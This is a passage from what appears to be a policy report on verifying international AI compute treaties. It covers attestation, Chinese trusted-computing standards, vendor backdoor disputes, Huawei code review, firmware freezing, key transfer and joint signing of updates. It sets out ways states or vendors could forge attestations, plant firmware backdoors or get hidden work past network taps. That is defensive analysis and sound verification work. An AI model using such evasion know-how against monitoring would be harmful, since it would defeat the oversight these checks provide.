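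The vendor could also certify a key that belongs to no device, as Nvidia could for a GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a manufacturer and a spy agency could use such a key to add a fake protected system to a network, but would not necessarily be able to read data in genuine systems already running. That may reassure a cloud customer, but the false report itself harms an inspector. Outsiders can sometimes forge reports too, as they can on AMD's Milan chips. The survey also cites the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in processor microcode that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software.

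### Taking key creation out of the vendor's hands

Caliptra includes a partial defence against a stolen device secret. When a new chip arrives, its owner can write random numbers into two 16-byte slots in the fuses. After a restart, the chip derives a new identity key from the device secret and these numbers. The owner registers the new key and rejects any other from then on. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker who already knows the device secret could intercept the connection during registration and submit a forged key.

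In the American data centre, the host might own the recorder and could then tell the vendor the numbers. The two states could instead fill one slot each and keep their numbers secret from each other. Neither state could then calculate the key alone, even if the vendor had kept a copy of the device secret, as long as the chip did not leak the numbers.

Inspectors could also replace the vendor's certificates with their own. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows for an identity certificate endorsed by the owner's organisation, in addition to the chip maker's certificate. If inspectors issued certificates only for keys they had watched real recorders create, the vendor could not get certificates for recorders that don't exist. Watching in person would give a rival state better evidence than a commercial audit, such as the Ernst & Young report that Apple (2026) published on its controls over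 server provisioning.

Using roots of trust from independent vendors makes a false report harder to produce, because two manufacturers would have to lie consistently. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually over a summer preview.

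All of those suppliers are American, so the same combination would not reassure China. A treaty could require one American and one Chinese chip in each recorder. Each chip would have to read the firmware directly from the flash memory and sign the hash it computed, because a chip that repeated the other's measurement would add no protection. The chips would also need a way to confirm that the recorder was running the code they had read.

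### A checklist for a passed attestation

If inspectors sent a fresh random number and have only the vendor's certificates and list, they can draw just the first two conclusions below. The others need further evidence.

| Conclusion | What the inspectors need besides a pass |
|---|---|
| A key that the vendor certified signed this hash | A genuine copy of the vendor's root key |
| Someone produced the report for this inspection | A new random number, which the report includes |
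| The report came from this recorder | A key that they matched to the device in person, and good reason to believe nobody else has a copy |
| The recorder started the code with this hash | The evidence for the previous conclusion, plus a check of the engine on sampled chips |
| Reviewers elsewhere can see the same release | An entry in a public log, under a root signed by a witness they trust |
| The code has no hidden function | A source review, and proof that the image came from that source |
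| No other code has run since the last visit | A record of every firmware change, which the firmware cannot rewrite |
| The traffic records are complete | Independent measurements of the traffic or computing |

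## National control of trusted chips: China's approach

Attestation that ends at a vendor's root key is only as trustworthy as the vendor, so a state may refuse any root of trust whose maker is subject to another government. China has taken this approach since the 2000s. In July 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign makers might build backdoors into chips and trigger them with special signals. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use "domestically developed controllable chips". China now has its own standard for security chips, its own cryptographic algorithms and lists of approved processors for state buyers.

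### A Chinese counterpart to the TPM

The TPM, which stores a computer's measurements, follows a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an international industry body. Version 2.0 of the specification is also an ISO/IEC standard. China's equivalent is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Like a TPM, it adds each new measurement to a running hash. The National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), which took effect in July 2021, sets the current rules for TCM commands.

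TCMs and TPMs traditionally use different algorithms. A TCM signs with SM2, hashes with SM3 (256-bit output) and encrypts with SM4, while a typical TPM uses RSA or ECDSA, SHA-256 and AES. A 2012 standard from the same Chinese agency, translated there as "State Cryptography Administration", already set requirements for the three SM algorithms.

The TCM also manages keys differently, using separate certificates for signing and encryption in what its designers call a double-certificate structure. In China's wider certificate system, a device usually makes its own signing key, while a state-supervised centre generates the encryption key and can keep a copy. With that copy, the centre could read data encrypted for the device but could not forge the device's attestation reports.

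These differences once made the chips incompatible. *Design of Compatibility Scheme on TCM Software Stack* describes a translation layer that let programs written for a TPM use a TCM with little or no change. But the 2020 standard's commands closely resemble those of TPM 2.0, even in names such as TCM2_Startup, and the TPM specification now allows the SM algorithms. The main difference today is which authority writes the standard and approves the chips.

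National algorithms protect China against hidden weaknesses in foreign standards, such as those the NSA may have put into two American standards. They do not protect against a dishonest vendor, which can sign a malicious update with SM2 as easily as with ECDSA. They also do not keep foreign inspectors out, because the specifications are public and anyone can write a program to check an SM2 signature.

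### Trusted Computing 3.0

China's doctrine for using these chips is called Trusted Computing 3.0, and its leading advocate is the computer scientist Shen Changxiang. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes version 1.0 as protection against breakdowns and version 2.0 as the TPM, which it criticises as too passive. Version 3.0 is supposed to work like an immune system that tells "self" from "non-self". It relies on Chinese cryptography and a chip under Chinese control.

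The key component is the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the main processor and checks the BIOS. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* explains how the company builds one into the BMC of its Kunpeng servers.

1. When the server receives power, the BMC starts first and runs measuring code that is fixed in the chip.
2. Using a separate TCM for the cryptography, it measures the BIOS and the boot loader before the main processor may run anything.
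3. It later measures the operating system's kernel, drivers and important programs, and compares the results with stored baseline values.
4. An agent in the operating system keeps reporting changes to the BMC.
5. If something does not match, the TPCM can stop a program, block a driver, disable processor cores or restart the server.

| | TPM | TCM | TPCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | An international industry body | China's cryptography regulator | China's national standards system |
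| When it acts | When other components send it commands | When other components send it commands | Before the main processor starts, and afterwards |
| Response to altered code | Records the hash | Records the hash | Can block the code or restart the server |

A TPCM could help China block a malicious update from a foreign vendor. Suppose a Chinese server has an Intel processor, and a US agency persuades Intel to sign a malicious update that is delivered in the BIOS. Intel's signature would be valid, but the TPCM would detect that the BIOS no longer matched its baseline and could refuse to start the server. This works only if a Chinese reviewer sets the baseline independently instead of copying the vendor's new hash. The TPCM also cannot detect malicious code in a processor's ROM, or a hidden function in a BIOS version that reviewers have already approved.

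The design concentrates power in whoever controls the baselines and the TPCM's firmware. In Huawei's version, that firmware is inside the BMC, and outside researchers have found serious flaws in many makers' BMCs. An assessor would need to ask who can update the firmware, and with whose key. Shen and colleagues also want a "trusted third party" to monitor cloud systems, and suggest that a government supervision department could do this. A foreign inspector would not accept that arrangement, though Chinese users may.

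Shen and colleagues give few measurements to support their claims for the doctrine, but they show that it had wide backing by 2016, with an industry alliance of more than 180 members and a deployment in the power grid's dispatching system. Shen's group continues the work in *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on a 2021 national standard, GB/T 40650.

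### Lists of approved processors

Standards matter more when the state buys only products that follow them. China's long-running Xinchuang campaign aims to replace Western hardware and software in government offices and state companies. Two state-backed centres, one for information security and one for state secrets, test products for the campaign. Their first list of processors, in December 2023, contained 18 models, all from Chinese companies.

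On 26 May 2026 the centres approved AI chips for the first time. According to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), the centres judge a product and its developer on core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, from design to maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* counts nine approved chips from seven companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and Hygon. Approval lasts three years, and in practice state buyers use the list as a catalogue. Cambricon, a leading Chinese chip maker, is not on the list, but submission is voluntary, so it did not necessarily fail the assessment.

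AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon had been on a separate procurement list since December 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* cites a Financial Times report that the aim was to increase public-sector use of domestic chips.

Being on the May list is weak evidence that a chip has no backdoor, because the criteria also reward self-sufficiency. A three-year approval may not cover firmware released later, so an assessor should check whether the centres examine each update.

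### Hygon and the limits of a licence

Hygon's main processors show how much control a state gains by licensing a foreign design. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its Zen design to two joint ventures with a Chinese investment company, for $293 million plus royalties. AMD held 51% of one venture and 30% of the other. The first processors, called Dhyana, appeared in 2018 and were so similar to AMD's that Linux needed only small changes to support them. Hygon did add the SM algorithms.

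In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon and its partners on its export blacklist, and AMD said it would not transfer any newer designs. Hygon has since sold further generations of processors, which it says it developed itself.

| What an assessor would want to control | Did the licence transfer it? |
|---|---|
| The root key for attestation | Yes. Hygon's certificates for encrypted virtual machines lead to a Hygon root key, so AMD cannot certify a Hygon chip |
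| The right to write and sign new firmware | Apparently, though only a check of the start-up ROM could show that no AMD key still works |
| Full understanding of the original design | Doubtful. AMD said in 2019 that it had protected the design against reverse engineering |
| Freedom from the original's flaws | No. Early Hygon chips share a design with AMD's first Zen processors, which had the EntrySign flaw in their microcode check |
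| Later designs and repairs from AMD | No, the US government could cut them off and did |

It is uncertain whether EntrySign affects Hygon's chips, because Google announced it for AMD's own processors and Hygon had changed the cryptography. But a buyer of a complex design has to assume it contains flaws the seller has not yet found.

The licence gave China protection against the attack that matters most here. If only Hygon can sign updates, a US court can no longer force AMD to alter a chip in Beijing. The remaining risk is that AMD put a backdoor into the original design before 2018. That attack would be much less flexible, because AMD would have had to choose the backdoor's function years in advance. Chinese engineers have also had time to look for it, though they have had to maintain a design they did not create, without AMD's help.

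### The call to review Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with official approval, called for a security review of Intel's products. *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products* (Geopolitechs, 2024) lists the association's five complaints.

| Complaint | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Frequent vulnerabilities | Strong that the flaws exist: researchers had published Downfall, Reptar and others |
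| Unreliable processors | Strong: users reported crashes on 13th and 14th generation Core i9 chips |
| Insecure remote management | Strong for BMCs in general, though many of the flaws are in other companies' code |
| A backdoor in the Management Engine | Weak: the engine has the necessary access, but no one has published a hidden function |
| Harm to China's interests | Political: it concerns Xinjiang, Taiwan and Intel's support for US chip policy |

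The association's strongest accusation was that Intel had put a backdoor in almost all its processors since 2008 as part of an NSA defence system, Lyons reported for The Register. The association said this system left "only the NSA" protected and everyone else "naked". The claim closely fits the HAP bit, an NSA-linked switch that turns the engine off, but the switch is about as consistent with ordinary caution as with a backdoor.

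China Daily's *Chinese cyber association calls for review of Intel products* adds that the association criticised Intel as a major beneficiary of the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law that subsidises domestic chip making. Intel replied the next day that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and had always prioritised security, according to DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024).

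A formal review could have been expensive for Intel, which got over a quarter of its 2023 revenue from China (CNN, 2024). China's 2020 rules require operators of critical infrastructure to assess the products they buy and request a review if they see a risk to national security. Government departments can also start one. Reviewers consider, among other factors, whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt supply, so a US export ban can count against a chip even if its firmware has no flaws.

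Micron, a US maker of memory chips, had gone through the full process in 2023. The regulator opened its review on 31 March and failed the company on 21 May, without publishing technical details. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips. By contrast, the government had taken no substantial action against Intel by the end of July 2025.

### The H20 summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had let Nvidia resume sales about two weeks earlier.

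The regulator's short statement gave three grounds for summoning Nvidia. Nvidia's chips had allegedly shown serious security problems, US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and US experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The statement did not name the experts (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator cited laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting material. Xinhua, China's state news agency, repeated the three grounds in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator's statement contained no test result, firmware sample or technical description of a flaw.

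A summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs stresses that the regulator had not opened a formal review like the one Micron faced. The summons was unusual because it relied mainly on what US politicians might require in future, as the Chip Security Act was then only a bill.

Nvidia denied the charge the same evening and published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August. It argued that a secret switch would be "a gift to hackers" because anyone who discovered it could use it. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with phone features that let an owner find or erase a lost handset, saying that those are optional software the user controls, whereas a hardware switch would be a permanent flaw.

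In its reply, Nvidia argues well against building in such a switch but offers no evidence that outsiders can check, such as source code or an independent review of the H20's firmware. The reply also addresses only part of China's worry, because Nvidia could be truthful about the H20 as sold and still hold a key that lets it change the chip later. Petrie's offline-licensing design suggests that Nvidia could use an update to add a shutdown function to the H100, which is from the same generation as the H20. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia could not rule out a future one, so both sides may have been right.

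In 2025 Nvidia defended software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". That argument is less persuasive now that Nvidia's location-checking software is compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

### Chinese restrictions up to December 2026

Two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. By the end of the year, the policy had become what *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* calls a ban on US-made AI processors, along with energy subsidies of up to 50% for companies that bought less efficient domestic chips.

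President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, but this time China held back. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said the H200 had yet to earn any revenue there. China relaxed its position in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could apply to buy a limited number if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, about an eighth of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese makers delivered in 2025. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) cites analysts who saw the decision as temporary relief for companies short of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

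Procurement records show that even a university with deep ties to China's military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

Since then the main pressure has come from Washington. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that after the US rule of 19 November on overseas data centres, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a Reuters report of 2 December that the two companies and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Chinese buyers are thus turning to local chips partly because they cannot count on getting American ones.

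### Security or industrial policy

One reading is that China restricts foreign chips because it fears them. That fear has a reasonable basis, since Congress was openly discussing tracking functions and Nvidia later confirmed that its software could indicate which country a chip was in. The August 2025 advice was also strictest for government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm.

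China may instead be using security as a convenient argument for protecting its chip makers. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a systematic effort to make companies "use domestic" when domestic chips were worse and scarcer than Western ones. The Straits Times gives both cybersecurity and concern for the domestic industry as reasons for the slow H200 approvals. The regulator's failure to publish technical evidence fits this interpretation, although security agencies often keep such evidence secret.

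In July 2026, China decided to let in some H200s. The chip had become no safer since December, but demand for computing had grown. This suggests that economic need largely determines how many foreign chips China accepts, while security has more influence on where they may go. The university's purchase fits the security explanation poorly but doesn't rule it out, because the university could run the chips on an isolated network.

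The two motives overlap, because a country that depends on imported chips can lose its supply in a crisis, and China's review rules treat that as a security risk in itself. The distinction still matters for a treaty. Better control over updates could ease China's fear of backdoors, but it would not satisfy a wish to build up Chinese suppliers, so China might insist on Chinese hardware even after engineers had solved the firmware problem.

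### The same doubt on the other side

If the traffic recorders used a Hygon processor and a TCM, and a Chinese company held the signing key, China could trust the recorders in both countries. The United States would then have all the worries that China had earlier.

| Maker of the recorder | Recorder in the Chinese data centre | Recorder in the American data centre |
|---|---|---|
| American | China fears spying, sabotage and false accusations | China fears that it hides violations |
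| Chinese | The United States fears that it hides violations | The United States fears spying, sabotage and false accusations |

The United States would have little legal reassurance, because China's intelligence law gives companies no independent court where they can challenge a request. A TPCM would add to the fear of sabotage, because it is designed with the ability to disable processor cores or restart a machine.

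US and European governments already treat Chinese equipment much as China treats Nvidia's. Since 2019 US law has barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and in 2022 the US communications regulator stopped approving their new models. Geopolitechs compares China's review system with a 2023 US rule on technology supply chains, and notes that the US rule singles out "foreign adversaries", whereas the text of China's measures names no country. Germany agreed with its network operators in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE components from core 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the companies' management software in the rest of the network by 2029. Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks even though British experts had inspected the company's code for years. Neither the US government nor China's regulator has published technical proof of a deliberate backdoor.

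National control can still contribute to a treaty if each state brings its own recorder. A Chinese and an American recorder could sit on the same link in the American data centre. China would rely on its own device, and the American host would reduce the risk of spying by limiting what that device could send out. The host could hide a training run from China only by keeping the traffic off the link. If the Chinese device reported traffic that never took place, the American record would contradict it. The disagreement would not show which record was false, so the states would need a third source of evidence, such as power readings or a visit to the servers.

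## Reviewing, freezing or replacing vendor firmware

If neither state will accept a recorder that the other state's company can reprogram, they can try to remove the company's ability to reprogram it or avoid depending on the company. They could review every firmware release before it runs, stop releases, give the signing key to someone else, pair the vendor's chip with a rival's, or measure the AI servers from outside. None of these options requires a joint body to sign updates, but each works only under certain conditions.

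### Reading the code and rebuilding it

Reviewing source code is useful only if the device runs that code, which a reproducible build can prove. The vendor gives both states the source code, the exact version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into an image) and the compiler's settings. Each state builds the image on its own computers, removes the signature from the vendor's copy, and compares the hashes of the two images.

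The same source can produce different hashes if the image records the build time or the compiler joins the files in a different order, so developers have to remove every such variation. The states must also examine the compiler, because a compromised one could add the same hidden function to both sides' builds, and the hashes would still match.

Britain has tried reviewing vendor code in Huawei's telephone-network equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its technical work, and from 2014 a board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair supervised it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, who needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. Huawei approved the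 centre's new premises to hold all of Huawei's source code.

The centre found it easier to read Huawei's source code than to confirm that it matched the finished firmware. It first tried to match source to finished images in 2011, but Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source. Huawei delivered the rest in 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every new package contained more code than before. By then, engineers could repeatably build only one of four pilot products. A year later, British operators still could not install the repeatable build because it depended on software versions their networks lacked.

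The HCSEC Oversight Board could not be confident that HCSEC had examined the code running in British networks, and it blamed Huawei's build process. Build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, some compilers gave different results from one run to the next, and components with the same version number differed significantly.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that the centre had matched eight product builds, but calls this "a bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, and the centre had to analyse each one. This variety would help an attacker, because a special image for one customer would not look unusual.

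The centre accepted images that differed from its own builds if it could explain the differences. A treaty should require identical hashes, because explaining a difference takes judgement and a hidden function can be very small.

In 2018 the centre also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later version had only six, but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But reviewers who are finding hundreds of flaws could easily mistake a deliberate one for an accident.

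Reviewers also learn about flaws before anyone has fixed them. The centre normally told NCSC, the operators and Huawei about flaws at the same time. But in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that Britain could protect itself first. Chinese reviewers of an American-made recorder might likewise keep a flaw to themselves and use it against recorders in the United States. A treaty could reduce this risk by having experts from both states work in the same room.

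US sanctions later disrupted the arrangement. In July 2020 NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that new US rules would prevent adequate checks on them (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021). Huawei had already begun replacing American components, which gave the centre more hardware to examine.

A traffic recorder should be easier to review than a telephone network, because it does one job and every unit can run the same image. In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations with about 39 staff, so a similar team could probably review every release for one simple device. But review works only if someone can stop the device from accepting unreviewed releases, and in the American data centre the host may want it to accept them.

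### Stopping updates for good

The states could close this gap by freezing the firmware after review. An ordinary chip stores a hash of the vendor's public key in its fuses and accepts any image the vendor has signed. A frozen chip would instead store the hash of one approved image, and its ROM code would start only an image with that hash, whoever had signed it.

Designers could also put the whole program in ROM, but they would have to finish it before making the chip. Raising the stored minimum version to its highest value would not freeze the chip's firmware, because the vendor could give a malicious image that same version number.

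A chip with frozen firmware keeps its flaws for as long as it is used. Huawei's equipment in Britain, though not frozen, gives some idea of how much work it takes to update or replace flawed hardware. Many of its boards used an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support. Huawei and the operators took 18 months to begin fixing the problem. They had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to fix. Engineers often had to visit the boards in person.

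Isolation makes unpatched flaws less dangerous. The NCSC noted that most British operators' networks kept outsiders away from vulnerable parts, and it knew of no attack in Britain that had used the flaws it found. A recorder without an internet connection would have similar protection, but its host could still attack it through the traffic it records.

Replacement is affordable only for cheap devices. Replacing 10,000 recorders at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $50 million, far less than replacing millions of AI chips. Freezing therefore suits small, isolated devices. It works poorly for AI chips because operators regularly need new drivers, which on Nvidia's GPUs come with new firmware.

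Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps that run no software. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Fixed circuits in each tap would read the addressing information in network traffic but never interpret the content. Designers might build these circuits with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture. Many FPGAs load their configuration from memory at start-up, so the states would have to freeze that configuration as well.

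### Giving the signing power to someone else

A new key holder could still repair flaws. The states would add a new public key to the chip, test it, and then blow a fuse that revokes the vendor's key. If they revoked the old key first, the chip might never start again. They would also need a chip with an empty fuse slot for the new key's hash, because it cannot overwrite an old one.

OpenTitan has a working design for part of this job. Its *Ownership Transfer* describes how a chip can pass to a new owner, for example when a company resells equipment. Slightly simplified, the procedure is as follows.

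1. The new owner checks that the chip is genuine. Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project, describes a certificate tied to an identity that the chip received from its creator.
2. The new owner creates several key pairs and gives the public keys to the previous owner.
3. The previous owner signs these public keys. The Silicon Creator can do this instead, though OpenTitan expects that to be rare.
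4. The new owner restarts the chip with the signed keys in a special area of memory.
5. The first replaceable stage of the start-up code, called ROM_EXT, checks the signature and installs the keys. From then on, it accepts the next stage only if the new owner has signed it.

In another version of the documentation, an owner has separate keys for authenticating the ownership settings, unlocking the chip for a transfer and activating a new owner. The owner could keep the unlocking key in a safe, so that someone who stole the code-signing key could not also transfer ownership of the chip.

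Caliptra has a similar procedure that also uses fuses. In CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an odd fuse count means ownership is bound to the chip. Since the count can only rise, inspectors who recorded it could later tell whether anyone had released the chip and locked it again.

However, the vendor's code still performs the check. OpenTitan's Silicon Creator signs ROM_EXT and can replace it after manufacture. If a government compelled the Creator to help, it could sign a ROM_EXT that accepts a secret second key as well as the new owner's, so the owner would only appear to be in control. ROM_EXT also contains the public key that OpenTitan uses to check the Creator's approval of a new owner. An assessor should find out whether the Creator could use its approval power without the current owner's consent.

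To remove this risk, the states would have to take over ROM_EXT too. They would need to sign the reviewed version with their own key before revoking the Creator's, because the ROM checks ROM_EXT's signature at every start. OpenTitan's existing way of revoking Creator keys protects only chips made afterwards, so the states would need a modified chip.

The vendor's code would then remain only in the ROM, where the objection is much weaker because the vendor would have had to plan its backdoor in advance, and inspectors could scan sampled chips and compare their ROM with the reviewed code. Scans can miss some alterations, though. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a circuit by changing only the silicon's chemical treatment, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

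The states would also have to agree on the new key holder, because either of them could misuse the key just as the vendor state could before. A takeover therefore works only if a third party that both states trust holds the key, or if updates are signed jointly. The new key holder would need the source code, the build tools and engineers who could maintain the firmware, perhaps without the vendor's help.

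### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest a design for flexHEG in which neither side has to trust the other's processor. Each side designs and makes its own to the same specification, and everything passes through both. In one version, the device locks if their outputs differ. A malicious update to the American processor would cause a mismatch instead of a false record, unless the Chinese processor produced the same false output.

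Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs were not working together. Aarne and Petrie consider the extra cost tolerable if it raises the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of an AI chip's price.

Both states would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Anyone who could tamper with it could make it ignore a mismatch, so it needs an enclosure that neither bloc can secretly open. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They leave the technical details of linking the processors to later work.

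The processors must also be different enough that one attack does not compromise both. If both used the same open-source network library, a single flaw could let an attacker change both outputs in the same way. But they must produce identical outputs in normal use. For a traffic recorder, designers could have the processors compare their records before signing them separately, because signatures made with different keys would never match.

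Pairing protects the record better than the service, because either vendor could stop the device by making its own processor disagree. Accidental faults would stop it too. If each processor made one error every 1,000 days on average, a fleet of 10,000 paired devices would have about 20 lockups a day. The states would need a quick way to restart a device and investigate the cause, or operators would soon want to remove it. A processor programmed to disagree could also leak information, roughly one bit each time, so Cankaya recommends that the states agree on a maximum number of faults.

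### Checking the servers from outside

The states could instead leave the AI chips' firmware alone and measure what the servers do. Two of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose work this way. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors measure quantities such as power. Inspectors then check whether the declared work explains the measurements, partly by repeating some of that work on machines they trust. States could add some versions of this equipment to existing data centres.

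Cankaya's design tries to do this without any digital device that both states must trust.

1. A tap on the link around a group of AI servers hashes all the traffic that crosses it.
2. A glass splitter sends the hashes to both the host and the inspectors. The host keeps the original data and recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is not sending out secrets.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
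4. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated room with at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and applies the treaty's rules.
6. A short result leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

Both states must still trust the splitters and one-way links, but these parts contain no logic. A splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Cankaya avoids shared electronics because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build them and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

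Random checks of records, like random checks of devices, can easily miss rare problems. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. If only ten of ten million records are false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance.

Baker and colleagues consider features inside the AI chips the most transparent source of evidence. A tap around a few hundred chips can capture users' requests, the model's answers and files, but not the calculations or the traffic between chips inside the group. To monitor training, the states would have to put a whole cluster inside one boundary or tap the much faster internal links. A host might also try to smuggle the results of hidden work past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit such leaks to less than a few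 kilobits a second, but not stop them completely.

Some firmware remains in the equipment. A tap's optical receiver contains a signal processor that turns light into bits. Power meters usually contain small computers, and the three trusted clusters need processors and perhaps GPUs, all with firmware. Each state can choose its own suppliers, and a false result from one cluster should differ from the results of the others. This protection fails if all three clusters share a vendor or a flaw.

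Cankaya also describes a way to use a powerful but untrusted GPU. A small trusted computer gives the GPU the inputs of a declared computation, withholds the result the host reported, and then compares the GPU's answer with that result. Malicious GPU firmware would therefore have no access to the answer it needed to fake. But the host supplies the inputs and could hide a message in them specifying what the firmware should return. Repeating some of the work on a different maker's hardware would make this attack harder.

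To let someone repeat a computation exactly, the host would have to record and report the hardware model, the AI model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Any of these can change how the results are rounded.

Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost. Nobody has yet built a key component, a filter with fixed circuits that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress.

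Zero-knowledge proofs let a host prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. They might eventually replace the isolated room, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters.

The times in the table are rough estimates, because no treaty has yet used any of these remedies.

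| Remedy | Remaining trust | Time to deploy | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every release | The compiler, the reviewers' skill, and whoever keeps unreviewed releases out | Months for a simple new device; Huawei's first repeatable build came six or seven years after the first attempt | Reviewers miss a hidden function, or the host installs an unreviewed release |
| Freeze the firmware | The original review and the ROM code that checks the hash | Soon after review if the chip supports it; otherwise years for a new chip | Someone finds a serious flaw that nobody can patch |
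| Take over the keys | The new key holder and the vendor's ROM | Months on a suitable chip; otherwise years for a new one | The vendor keeps control of the code that checks the new key |
| Pair two processors | The part that compares the outputs, and its enclosure | Years, because the detailed design does not exist | Both processors share a flaw, or one side keeps stopping the device |
| Check from outside | Splitters, one-way links, guards, and each state's own machines | Months for basic meters; longer for taps and trusted clusters | Small violations escape the sample, or hidden work bypasses the taps |

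## Joint signing of updates: thresholds, expiry and vetoes

Rival states are unlikely to agree on one new holder for a vendor's signing key. Joint signing avoids that choice by requiring valid signatures from several parties before a device accepts an update. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n signers suffice. A government that compelled its own company to sign an altered image would still need signatures from people it cannot compel. But signers who can block a malicious update can also block a repair, so a badly chosen rule could let one state disable another's equipment.

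### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a design that relies on joint signing. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, open-source "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules by blocking the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

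The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can update the firmware decides what the AI chip may do. That could be the chip's owner or a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. A simpler device such as the traffic recorder could use the same update rule.

### The algorithm line by line

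Petrie and Aarne write the rule as a short program with four inputs: the new image, a list of signatures with each signer's name, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k.

1. It hashes the image with SHA-256. Every signature must match this one hash, so signers cannot accidentally approve different images.
2. It starts an empty set of valid signers.
3. It takes the first signature and skips it if the signer's name is not on the authorised list.
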